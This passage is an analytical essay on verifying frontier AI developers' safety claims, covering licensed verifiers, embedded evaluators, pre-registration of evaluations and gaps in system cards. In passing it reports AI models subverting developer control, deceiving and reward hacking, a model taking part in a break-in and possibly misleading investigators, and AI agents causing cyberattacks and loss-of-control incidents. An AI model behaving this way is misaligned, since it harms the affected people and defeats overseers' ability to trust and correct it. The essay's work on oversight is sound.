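An outsider can check some claims much more easily than others. *Position: Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) rates laws and standards by whether anyone could verify the claims they call for. SB 53 gets the worst rating because independent verifiers lack the necessary access at scale, and a developer can comply with the act while they still lack it. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit, does better because it covers narrower claims, such as how a system handles specified inputs, which a third party can reproduce. The claim that Astra answered 38 of 60 questions correctly is narrow in this way, unlike the claim that its risks are acceptable.

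A verifier checking the figure of 38 would start with the logs. It could recount all 1,920 answers, find the most frequent answer to each question and recalculate both published percentages. The gap between the raw and refusal-adjusted scores depends on 16 questions, so one person could read all 512 responses to them in a day or two and check whether OpenAI's refusal detector classified them correctly.

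Accurate logs can still come from the wrong version of a model, so the verifier would also rerun the test on the saved checkpoint with the recorded settings. It could easily repeat a multiple-choice test in full. Astra's browser attack took more than a day, so the verifier would probably repeat only a sample of the tasks in tests like that one. It can rerun tests only if the developer keeps the checkpoint and the test environment, which SB 53 doesn't require.

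A verifier cannot find omitted tests by repeating the reported ones. It needs records that nobody prepared for it, such as the list of jobs on the developer's computing cluster. It could pick evaluation runs from that list at random and look for each one in the report. Suppose a developer made 200 runs that it should have reported and left out ten. A verifier that checks 30 of the 200 has an 81% chance of finding at least one of the ten. If the developer left out only one, the chance is 15%. Random checks can therefore expose repeated omissions but will probably miss the single result that a developer most wants to hide, so the verifier also needs to interview staff who feel free to talk.

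Most of this work doesn't require a mature science of testing, because a verifier can show that a report left out a test even if the test was poor.

Checking the paperwork is not enough for some risks. The evaluation group Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. The danger from internal use may also depend on whether the company's monitoring covers every copy of the model, and an evaluator has to be inside the company during development to check that.

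### Licensed verifiers and annual audits

The FRONTIER Act would require every large developer to have an annual independent audit of its compliance. A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to retain an independent verification organisation licensed by the new Under Secretary of Commerce. The verifier would assess the company continuously and could see unredacted records at any time.

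The verifier would have a harder job than the auditor. It would judge whether the company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the Office of Rep. Trahan explains as enough mitigation that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. No test measures that balance, so two competent verifiers could disagree about the same Astra results, and the company would choose which of them to hire.

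If a verifier determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could then issue the provisional 45-day order. A final order would require a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order. The act would also limit the government's power by making this the only way for a federal body to restrict a frontier model on these grounds.

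The 72 hours begin when the verifier reaches its conclusion, and a hesitant verifier could take weeks. "Imminent" is also a strict standard. OpenAI's decision to treat Astra as High for biology would probably not have met it, so the referral rule would leave out many of the results a regulator would most want to hear about early.

Illinois's annual audits begin in 2028, and how much they reveal will depend on what auditors are allowed to examine. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, criticizes OpenAI's June proposal for a federal law because its annual audit would test whether a company follows its own framework, but not whether its report is complete or its redactions are justified. Illinois's audits will have the same weakness if auditors check only compliance with the framework.

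California is building a supply of AI verifiers before it requires anyone to use them. On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which sets up a state registry of AI auditors (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). The state has until January 1, 2028 to certify the verification organisations, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026).

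In November a state report went further. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists mandatory outside oversight among its new proposals. The state would set baseline standards, and licensed verifiers would turn them into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings. If the legislature enacts the proposal, it would resolve most of ARI's complaints.

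### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised a faster form of independent checking through embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access much like an employee's. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to this on September 12, 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

Anthropic reported its progress a month later in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, and METR would publish its risk assessments. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describes the terms. Six METR employees have desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data or privileged exchanges with lawyers, and normally can't see the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions and can demand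 redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can say publicly if it thinks the redactions are excessive.

OpenAI announced its arrangements on November 16. In a statement reproduced in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company offered assessors checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with staff "based on what each evaluation needs".

| Evaluator | Company | Team or duration, where stated | Subject |
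|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people | Risk levels, incidents and company practices |
| Accenture | Anthropic | – | Safety practices, through its AI business, Faculty |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks | What OpenAI's own alignment tests miss |
| METR | OpenAI | Two assessments | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
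| Goodfire | OpenAI | – | Analysis of models during training |

Transluce's review is the closest of these to a check on internal evaluations. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to examine how well the company's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. The review could reveal that a test is badly designed, which a regulator would struggle to learn even from a full set of scores.

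OpenAI's terms are more restrictive than Anthropic's. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying a TechCrunch story, reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI picks the employees Apollo can talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI may withhold information for security or intellectual property reasons, but has promised not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavorable. Apollo can publish its conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the evidence Apollo publishes to support them.

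In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz is pleased with the choice of evaluators but argues that these terms fall short of the employee-level access that Altman pledged. That seems right, because an employee can follow a suspicion from one model to another, whereas Apollo would have to renegotiate its terms to do so. One term does help readers judge the results. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo may publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work, so if OpenAI refuses something important, Apollo can at least report that its access was incomplete.

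Embedded evaluators also depend on employees who will speak to them. In October OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this. Whatever the reason for the firings, evaluators will learn less if staff believe they could be fired for speaking candidly.

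Both companies have provided access or signed agreements for it within about two months of promising it. No law required them to, and they can end the arrangements. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. It admits the comparison is imperfect, and the biggest difference is that a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

### What regulators can do now

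A regulator needs people who understand the tests, a secure way to receive the results, and the power to demand more or stop a model. The three most important bodies have these to very different degrees.

Early in 2026, California's Office of Emergency Services had not released its official reporting system, and developers had to use contact details on its website, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*. The office's recruitment of Chen suggests it is acquiring some expertise, but it cannot order a test or shut down a model.

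California's strongest current power is to sue. In November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, and ITPro reports that he counted 80 incidents involving a loss of control. A lawsuit may deter other companies, but it comes after the harm. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the state's November proposals would let officials halt a model immediately if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe. The developer could then challenge the order in court, and the Office of Emergency Services would investigate what went wrong.

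These proposals would also cut the normal deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A shorter deadline helps only if someone competent is available to read the report. Legislators can introduce the necessary bills from December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers.

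The EU AI Office has much stronger legal powers, since the Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and order a recall. On June 1, 2026, the EU also established a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, with at most three from any one country. According to TNW, the panel can issue a "qualified alert" about a model that presents a concrete risk across the EU, and the alert activates the Commission's investigative powers. A third of the panel, or 20 members, can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a company. This partly compensates for the AI Office's difficulty in asking about tests it doesn't know exist, though panel members may not know about them either.

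The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models before release by agreement with developers. The Great American AI Act, the House draft of June 2026, would have established CAISI in law and authorized $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029. According to a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan, CAISI could also have collected fees and paid technical experts above the normal government scale. The later FRONTIER Act instead has the new Under Secretary license verifiers, and no comparable sum appears in the official summary of its nine sections.

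At that level of funding, the main constraint would be finding specialists rather than paying for computing. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models, according to TNW, and $100 million would cover that amount 250 times. The agency would not need an enormous staff. If five companies each release four models a year, and checking each report occupies six specialists for a month, the work comes to 120 person-months, or ten people working full time for a year. But those ten would be hard to find because AI companies want to hire them too.

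A legal power can also be nearly useless if the agency that holds it is understaffed. OpenAI's June proposal would have made CAISI's tests mandatory before release, but CAISI could not have blocked a model, and a company could have released its model if CAISI missed the deadline. Khan points out that such a requirement is only as strong as the agency's capacity to keep up. She adds that the government's advantages, including classified intelligence and weapons expertise, will be hard to use until it has the right clearances and data-sharing arrangements.

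### Who pays the verifiers, and who is qualified

Verifiers depend on the companies they check. METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing that evaluators are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the labs", CalMatters reports. An evaluator that hopes to return next year may phrase a criticism gently or accept a narrower scope, even if it never falsifies a result.

Accenture's position is more awkward because Anthropic pays directly for Accenture's evaluation and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture would not meet the standard proposed in an open letter by a group of evaluators, which argues that embedded evaluators should not have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

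METR's Hugging Face investigation shows that outside investigators can depend on a developer even for their tools. METR used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with free credits from OpenAI, to read more than 70,000 messages from about 1,200 agents. A version of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled them.

A legislature could still make developers pay for verification but not let them choose the verifier. California's experts suggest that the state consider assigning verifiers itself and revoking the licences of those that lose their independence or technical skill. If the state assigned verifiers, developers could not reward a lenient report with another contract. The FRONTIER Act lets developers choose and relies on licensing, plus an annual report to Congress on whether verifiers remain independent of the industry. That report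 might document the problem well without solving it. The June House draft was wrong to make verifiers immune from claims for losses caused by models they had audited. Immunity might attract more firms to the work, but it would also give them less reason to be careful.

Assigning verifiers works only if there are enough of them. METR is already working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and the other specialist groups are small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects a team that size to spend most of its time keeping up with the company's documents and to leave much of the company unexamined.

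He is right if the job is to audit the whole company. The problem is much smaller if the job is to recount the logs of a few dangerous-capability tests, repeat some of them and look for missing runs. Legislators who want results soon could start with that narrower task and leave the overall judgement of safety until more people can do it. The government could also hire the evaluators itself. Khan thinks this might be faster and more independent than building a private industry of verifiers, since there are only about five frontier developers to cover. It would remove the problem of payment, but some of the companies have reason to distrust the officials who would do the checking after the government's suspension in June.

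## The case for registering evaluations before they are run

An outside verifier can recount a developer's logs and look for missing runs, but can't learn from either check what the developer meant to do. Suppose a company reports several biology and cyber tests and nothing on chemical weapons. It may never have considered chemical weapons, it may have planned a test and run out of time, or it may have run one and disliked the result. The report looks the same in all three cases. If the company had filed a dated plan before it started, a reader could at least tell whether it had intended to test for chemical weapons risks.

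Pass marks raise the same problem. A score of 64% is reassuring if the mark is 70% and alarming if it is 60%. A reader who sees only the final report must trust that the developer chose the mark before seeing the score.

Developers can also choose which test to report, because there are usually several reasonable ways to test for the same danger, such as with multiple-choice or open-ended questions, with or without web search, or with different automated graders. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing each of five variants of a test. If the variants are independent, the model fails all five with a probability of 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the developer has about a 67% chance of getting at least one pass that it can truthfully report. A reader who sees only that pass will think a dangerous model had only a 20% chance of passing.

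Real variants overlap because they use similar questions to test the same model, so the true chance of a false pass would probably be between 20% and 67%. A plan reduces that chance to 20% if the developer names one variant in advance, and to about 6% if it names all five and promises to call the model safe only after at least three passes.

None of this requires dishonesty. When a model fails a safety test, staff will naturally look for faults in the test and will often find some, but they have less reason to look when the model passes.

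### What goes into a plan

The most detailed proposal for AI comes from Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, a protocol that takes evaluators through six phases:

1. **Goals and objectives.** The evaluators write down why they are testing, which model version or behaviour they are testing, what would count as a successful evaluation, and what staff, money and access they have.
2. **Evaluation design.** They survey the available methods, choose one, and justify the choice by something better than its popularity. They also specify how they will analyse the results.
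3. **Project plan.** They draft the stages, timetable and expected outputs, ask colleagues for comments, and register the plan.
4. **Data collection.** They set up the test, try it on a small scale if it is new, run it in full and clean the data.
5. **Data analysis.** They look over the data, carry out the analysis they planned, measure the uncertainty and investigate odd results.
6. **Conclusions and review.** They draw conclusions, note what went wrong, decide what to do next and complete the registration.

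At step 3.2, the evaluators deposit everything from the first two phases, plus the project plan, in a repository that date-stamps it. They can leave out sensitive or irrelevant details, such as the team's names and the exact timetable. At step 6.4, they add the final report, with appendices such as the prompts and grading rules, and explain every departure from the plan. Carro and colleagues call these two deposits the desirable minimum. A team that wants a fuller record can use version-control software to log each change as it happens.

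Evaluators may revise the test after the small-scale trial, or the analysis after a first look at the data, as long as they document the change. In the biology test of its model Astra, for example, OpenAI could have registered a rule to count refusals as wrong answers, noticed how many questions the model refused, and added the second score. A reader would then know that OpenAI had added the score after seeing the refusals, and why.

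Evaluators can make the plan public or show it only to a review board or a secure third party. Scientists already have both public and private options, since repositories such as the Open Science Framework will date a plan and keep it hidden until the researchers release it. Making the plan public lets outsiders point out mistakes before anyone has spent money on the test.

Carro and colleagues wrote the protocol mainly for small and medium-sized teams, and they doubt that it covers everything a large company does to test a frontier model. They also leave out how to use results to decide on release, who would run the register, and how those people would handle proprietary or hazardous information. Two of the ten authors work at the EU's AI Office, which would be an obvious home for the register, though they wrote in a personal capacity.

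### Committing to a decision rule

A regulator mostly wants to know what the developer will do if the result is bad, so a useful plan needs a decision rule as well as a method. The STREAM reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues comes close to this by having developers report what evidence would falsify their overall conclusion about the model, and whether they registered those conditions beforehand.

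The overall conclusion needs its own rule because test results can conflict. Astra passed the indicative mark on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI decided to treat it as High. OpenAI could have registered a rule that passing two of the four marks would be enough for that decision, with refusals counted as correct answers. Without such a rule, a reader can't tell whether OpenAI would have made the same decision if Astra had passed only two.

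Under STREAM, a developer need only report whether it registered its conditions, so one that didn't can meet the criterion by saying so. This disclosure is still useful because readers then know to be more suspicious of a narrow pass.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) already pre-registers some of its work, and Carro and colleagues report that it does so to speed up its evaluations while maintaining quality. Pre-registration can save time because a team that has settled its analysis in advance doesn't have to argue about it in the last few days before a release. AISI also wants to eventually attach a set of tests to each capability threshold and define in advance which results would exceed it.

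AISI's tests come in tiers. Quick automated tests take one to two weeks, including the report. If the results are worrying, AISI moves on to manual testing for another week or two, and then, if necessary, to several weeks of expert red-teaming or experiments with human participants. A developer could register a branching plan like this, with the score that triggers each later tier. It then couldn't justify stopping after the quick tests if the model exceeded the score for the next tier.

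Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, proposes that developers register the categories of harm, the rate of harm they want to be able to detect, how they will sample prompts, and how they will decide. The detectable rate is the least familiar of these and perhaps the most useful. If a model gives harmful answers to a fraction p of prompts, the chance that n independent prompts produce no harmful answers is (1 − p)^n. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts.

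| True rate of harmful answers | Chance of a clean result on 520 prompts | Prompts needed to cut that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 |

Finding no harmful answers to 520 prompts provides quite a lot of evidence about common harms but almost none about rare ones. Anyone can calculate before the test how rare a harm that number of prompts is likely to detect. If a developer registers that it wants to detect a rate of 1 in 1,000 with 520 prompts, a regulator can object while there is still time to write more prompts.

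Kaur also derives the decision rule from how bad each of the two possible mistakes is. Let L be how many times worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay an acceptable one, and let O be the odds, before the test, that the model is unsafe. The developer should release the model only if the odds after the test are no higher than 1/L, so a clean result has to cut the odds by a factor of at least L × O. With even odds and L = 100, that factor is 100. If an unsafe model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and an acceptable one to 0.5%, the developer needs 915 clean answers. If both rates are a tenth as high, it needs 9,204. People will disagree about L, but a developer that has registered a value of 100 can't lower it to 10 unnoticed after running out of prompts.

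The one weakness in Kaur's proposal is that it only asks developers to register before they decide on deployment. A developer could meet that deadline after finishing all its tests, when it already knows which categories and criteria would make the model look good. To prevent this, developers have to register before the first run.

### Twelve tests against a list of hazards

In a hypothetical case, a regulator publishes a list of seven hazards, and a developer registers 12 tests and later submits a final report.

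| Hazard on the regulator's list | Registered tests | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 1, 2, 3 | All three, with a new mark for test 2 |
| Chemical weapons | 4, 5 | Test 4 only |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | None | Nothing |
| Cyberattacks | 6, 7, 8 | Tests 6 and 7 only |
| Loss of control | 9, 10 | Both, as planned |
| Manipulation of people | 11 | As planned |
| Faster AI research | 12 | As planned |

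The developer never planned a test for nuclear and radiological weapons, and neither its plan nor its report mentions them. Someone who compared only those two documents would conclude that the developer had left nothing out. A reader can notice a hazard missing from the plan only by checking the plan against a list of hazards that someone other than the developer wrote.

Tests 5 and 8 are missing from the report for different reasons. The staff never started test 8, a month-long attack on a simulated company network, because management brought the release forward. They ran test 5, on fixing failed steps in chemical synthesis, but left it out after the model did better than they had hoped. The regulator can tell from the plan that two results are missing, but not that one of them exists. To find out, it would have to ask and then check the answer against the logs or the computing records.

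Checking for omissions is much easier with a plan. Random checks will probably miss a single omitted run, but a verifier can use the plan to search directly for a specific one, such as test 5.

In test 2, the developer registered that it would treat a score of 60% or more as dangerous. The model scored 64%, but the final report uses a threshold of 70%. There may be a good reason for the change, such as an error in the expert scores used to set the original threshold. The developer would have to give that reason when it completed the registration, and the regulator could decide whether to believe it. Without the registered plan, the regulator would see a score six points below the threshold and would not look further.

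The other nine tests went as planned. But the developer may have run a thirteenth test without registering it, and that test would not appear in any of these documents. Registration therefore works best alongside a duty to log every relevant test, with random checks of the computing records.

How well the list works depends heavily on who writes it and how detailed it is. AISI found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area is weak evidence of low scores in the others. If tests 6 and 7 both cover websites, the row for cyberattacks looks nearly full although nobody has tested attacks on power stations. Existing laws provide only a rough starting point. For example, a regulator that relied on the definitions in California's SB 53 would not object if the developer dropped tests 11 and 12, because the act lists neither manipulation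 nor faster AI research.

The list also shouldn't force developers to run pointless tests. Kaur argues that some harms may be so rare that no practical set of prompts could rule them out, and that developers should then admit this and name the other evidence they rely on. The row for nuclear weapons could contain such an explanation instead of a test. This would be far more informative than an unexplained blank, because officials could dispute the explanation.

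### Two registered studies from 2026

Researchers have already registered evaluations of language models. One very large example, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), examined whether models that behave safely when questioned directly still do so inside a scaffold, the software that companies put around a model. It tested six models on four sets of questions covering social bias, truthfulness, unnecessary or missing refusals, and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. The first let the model use simple tools, the second had another copy of the model criticize the answer, and the third, called map-reduce, had the model split each question into parts for separate copies to answer.

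Gringras registered the hypotheses, the scoring rules and the main analysis on the Open Science Framework. Under this plan, two scores would count as equivalent if they were within two percentage points of each other. After exclusions, the main analysis covered 60,112 responses.

Models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when they answered directly, 75.1% with tools, 75.0% with a critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. The tool and critic scaffolds had statistically detectable effects, but these fell within the registered margin. Because Gringras had registered the margin beforehand, he could not widen it to dismiss an awkward result or narrow it to claim a discovery.

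The drop under map-reduce may be partly an artefact. When the model split up a multiple-choice question, it usually lost the answer options, so the copies working on the parts had nothing to choose from. In a follow-up experiment, Gringras gave models matched questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. Changing the format moved the score by about 5 to 20 points on four of the five question sets, though not always in the same direction. The two formats also used different scoring methods, so the gap doesn't measure a change in the model itself. But a developer that could choose its format after seeing both scores could substantially improve its result by reporting the higher one.

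The study also shows how much can go wrong with a plan. Only one of four predictions about particular sets of questions came true. The report lists nine deviations from the registration, but four no longer apply because the final analysis follows the plan. The other five include replacing the main statistical model, adding a sixth language model and setting the wrong length limit for some answers.

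The most serious mistake was in the questions on sycophancy. The original questions turned out to be factual questions about AI, which don't measure sycophancy. Gringras registered an addendum with new questions and kept the old ones as a comparison. The one successful prediction, that a critic would make models less sycophantic, depends on the new questions, although early data collection had used the old ones. The effect was only 2.1 points, so a careful reader might discount it. Without the plan, that reader would probably never have learned that the questions were replaced.

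A second registration, for another follow-up, went worse. The plan called for fresh questions, but all 600 that Gringras used also appeared in the main study, and Gringras didn't run the planned statistical tests. Registration doesn't ensure that people follow their plans, but here it made the departures easy to find, partly because Gringras listed them. Gringras had no product to sell, and a company with a release date might be less forthcoming.

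*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) addresses a loophole in ordinary registration. Because anyone can query a released model as often as they like, a researcher can try many prompts, find one that gives the desired answer, and register it as if they hadn't tried it yet. The paper is about researchers who use language models to classify data, but safety testing has the same loophole.

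One proposal is for researchers to register a study for a model that doesn't exist yet. The researcher finishes the procedure on current models, specifies which future models would qualify, and runs the real analysis on the first qualifying model a company releases. A prompt that misleads one model often fails to mislead the next.

To test this, Thomas and colleagues used two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models looked for AI-written text in scientific peer reviews from 2020, all presumably written by people. In the other, models judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, although the later day was no lower on average. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models from four companies, and counted a combination as a successful manipulation if it moved the result at least three percentage points away from the truth in the desired direction.

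On the next model, 73.9% of the previously successful manipulations failed in the first task and 72.7% in the second. The failure rate was at least 60% when the hypothetical cheat chose strategically which combination to register, and at least 50% when all the models came from one company. The team then registered its own experiment on March 25, 2026 and waited for the next eligible model, xAI's Grok 4.20. Of the seven combinations that had produced a false result on the previous model, six failed to do so on Grok.

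Seven cases on one new model is a small sample, and over a quarter of the manipulations survived in the larger comparison. Still, an AI developer could apply the same idea by registering its tests before the final version of a model exists. The protection would probably be weaker, because the developer's staff can try out tests on interim checkpoints, which resemble the final version much more closely than one company's model resembles another's.

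### Exploratory tests and changing models

A red team can register the limits of its search without registering each step, even though a good attacker follows whatever seems promising and can't list the prompts in advance. Carro and colleagues illustrate this with a 2023 project in which researchers looked for prompts that would make GPT-3 produce false statements. The researchers had not registered it, so Carro and colleagues reconstructed what a plan would have contained: the model version, a limit of 20,000 statements for people to label, a comparison of 100 new prompts with 100 ordinary ones, and a target of raising the rate of false statements from about 30% to over 70%. Such a plan would have left the researchers free to find the prompts however they liked.

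The plan should also specify what counts as one trial. If an expert sends a model a hundred messages, basing each on the last reply, Kaur counts this as one trial because the messages are not independent. A second trial means starting again with a different person or random seed. If a developer registered five such campaigns of 40 hours each, it would have to account for all five, including any that broke the model's safeguards.

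Some exploratory testing is too open-ended even for this. AISI sometimes gives its testers only a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, to see how far the model gets. Carro and colleagues concede that their protocol doesn't suit purely exploratory work. But registration matters much less there, because a flaw is real however testers find it. As Kaur points out, a reproducible harmful output shows that the model is capable of it, while a clean result doesn't rule that capability out. Regulators could therefore act on bad results from any test, but give full weight to good results only if the developer had registered the test.

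Models also change during testing. SecureBio received updated versions of GPT-6.2 Astra partway through its work, so a plan naming only the original version would have been out of date. The developer can instead register a rule for choosing the version, such as the last checkpoint before release with its safeguards off. Thomas and colleagues recommend in their template for registering studies that such a rule be precise enough for an outsider to decide whether a new model qualifies. Carro and colleagues suggest separating the tests used to track progress during training from those saved for the finished model.

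A precise plan can also help evaluators catch accidental errors. Gringras had to discard 2,000 responses because the service had supplied Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro, the model under study.

Time is a harder problem. Carro and colleagues warn that their protocol suits neither very short timelines nor routine tests with settled methods, and a company preparing a release may often face both. But much of the planning would carry over from one model to the next. OpenAI used the same 60 biology questions on several models in the autumn of 2026. It could register that test once, including its mark and how it treats refusals, and file a short amendment when something changed.

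### Sealed and public plans

Companies have good reasons not to publish their evaluation plans. A competitor could work out from the test dates when a new model is due, and anyone who saw the questions could train a model on them. Details of a test of a model's weapons knowledge might also help someone build a weapon.

The developer can avoid most of these problems by sealing the plan. It can deposit the plan with a regulator or in a repository that keeps it hidden until the report is ready. It can also keep the plan to itself and publish only a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that software calculates from the file. Changing a single character of the plan changes the hash, so once the developer releases the plan, readers can recalculate the hash and confirm that they have the original.

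Sealing creates a new way to cheat. A developer could seal five plans, each with a different variant of the same test, run all five, and open only the one that the model passed. Its chance of a false pass would be back at 67%, and the opened plan would have a genuine time stamp. A register of sealed plans therefore has to number each plan, publish how many the developer has filed for each model, and make the developer open or account for all of them. A hash on the company's own website doesn't prevent this kind of cheating, because nobody counts how many plans the company has sealed.

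Outsiders can't comment on a sealed plan either. A sensible compromise would be a public entry naming the hazard, the type of test and the date of deposit, plus a sealed part containing the questions and the timetable. The regulator could read both parts and suggest changes. McCaslin and colleagues want an independent body to vouch for hazardous details in published reports, and that body could also confirm that the test matched the sealed plan.

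### Late registration and trivial tests

A time stamp proves that a plan existed on a certain date, but not that the developer hadn't already run the test. A company could run five variants in secret, pick the one its model passed, and register it the next day.

A developer could run an evaluation secretly and register it only after the model passes. A regulator can make this risky by reviewing the plan and asking for changes. If the regulator asks for a different grader or two more rewordings of each question, the developer can no longer be sure that the model will pass again. Carro and colleagues argue that even minor compulsory changes can prevent covert registration after the fact. A verifier can also check dated computing records for runs of the test from before the developer deposited the plan. The regulator could also require an executive to sign a statement that nobody has run the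 test yet.

A developer could also fill its plan with tests that the model is very likely to pass. Suppose it registers 50 prompts to test for a harm that occurs once in every thousand answers. The model has a 95% chance of giving no harmful answers (0.999^50), and the regulator would see that hazard listed as tested. Requiring the developer to register the lowest rate of harm that the test can reliably detect would reveal how weak it is.

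For tests that don't have a simple rate, Kaur recommends a positive control, in which the developer runs the same test on a reference model that it knows has the dangerous capability. If the test fails to find the capability there, a clean result on the new model means very little. Kaur notes that AI companies often build such reference models but almost never report how often their tests detect the capability in them. Running the test on safe models matters too, because a test that flags them nearly as often as dangerous ones is almost as useless as one that misses the capability.

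Somebody has to read each plan closely enough to notice these weaknesses and early enough for the developer to fix them. That work would fall to the same few specialists regulators need to check the final reports.

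## What developers leave out today

What a reporting duty or a register of tests would add depends on what developers leave out today. Five reviews since 2025 have tried to measure this. All five rely mainly on what companies have made public, so they can show that a result is missing, but usually not whether the developer is withholding it or never ran the test.

### Models released with almost no safety results

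The largest gap is a model released with no safety results. Bowen and colleagues reviewed six developers' disclosures, mostly on models from 2024, and found no safety evaluation in the report on V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Alibaba, also a Chinese company, had published one brief test, in which its Qwen2 model rarely complied with requests about crime, fraud, pornography or privacy.

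Some developers still published very little in 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence collected up to June 3. On risk assessment, they gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−. Alibaba, DeepSeek, France's Mistral and China's Z.ai got an F because they offered "little to no substance to assess".

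The Future of Life Institute concedes that it often can't tell whether a company has poor practices or just discloses too little about them. It sent every company a survey to fill the gaps, but of the four that received an F, only Z.ai replied. Chinese companies must also undergo government security assessments before deployment, so officials there may hold results that the public doesn't. However, no binding national rule in China explicitly covers frontier risks.

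The institute also grades companies on information sharing, but that grade is less useful here because it depends partly on whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence.

### Tests of only one version

Bowen and colleagues looked in particular for tests of each model with and without its safeguards, since either set of results alone can mislead a regulator. Of the six developers, only OpenAI had clearly reported both.

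| Developer and models | Tests without safeguards | Tests with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Detailed results | Detailed results |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Whether a "low-refusal" version crossed each threshold | None |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | None | Dangerous-capability tests, but no refusal rates |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | Unclear: cyber tests "without guardrails", though the models still refused some requests | Unclear: one sentence on weapons, with no version given |
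| Alibaba, Qwen2 | None | One brief test |
| DeepSeek, V3 | None | None |

Google's omission was probably the most serious. It had published nothing on what Gemini 1.5 could do without its safeguards, even though its cloud service let customers fine-tune the model on any data they liked, so they could easily train the safeguards away. Outside evaluators couldn't provide that information, because they mostly tested the released versions too.

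Bowen and colleagues wrote their review to support a proposal, and they describe each company's disclosures without scoring them. But they name the documents they read, so anyone can check their count. The review's age is a bigger weakness, because OpenAI has since given SecureBio several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra to test, including one with no biological safeguards.

Bowen and colleagues define a pre-mitigation model as one that refuses nothing. By that definition, neither of Astra's published scores on OpenAI's biology test is a pre-mitigation result, because the model refused many of the questions.

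### Details that change what a score means

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) is the closest reading of individual system cards. It scores the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against the STREAM reporting standard. The researchers chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. For most of the tests, two of the researchers separately judged whether the report met each criterion. All three then settled any disagreements and sent their findings to the companies for comment.

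STREAM has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test. The best-documented test in each report met the following numbers of criteria at least partly:

| Report | Criteria met at least partly | Criteria that applied |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 11 | 20 |
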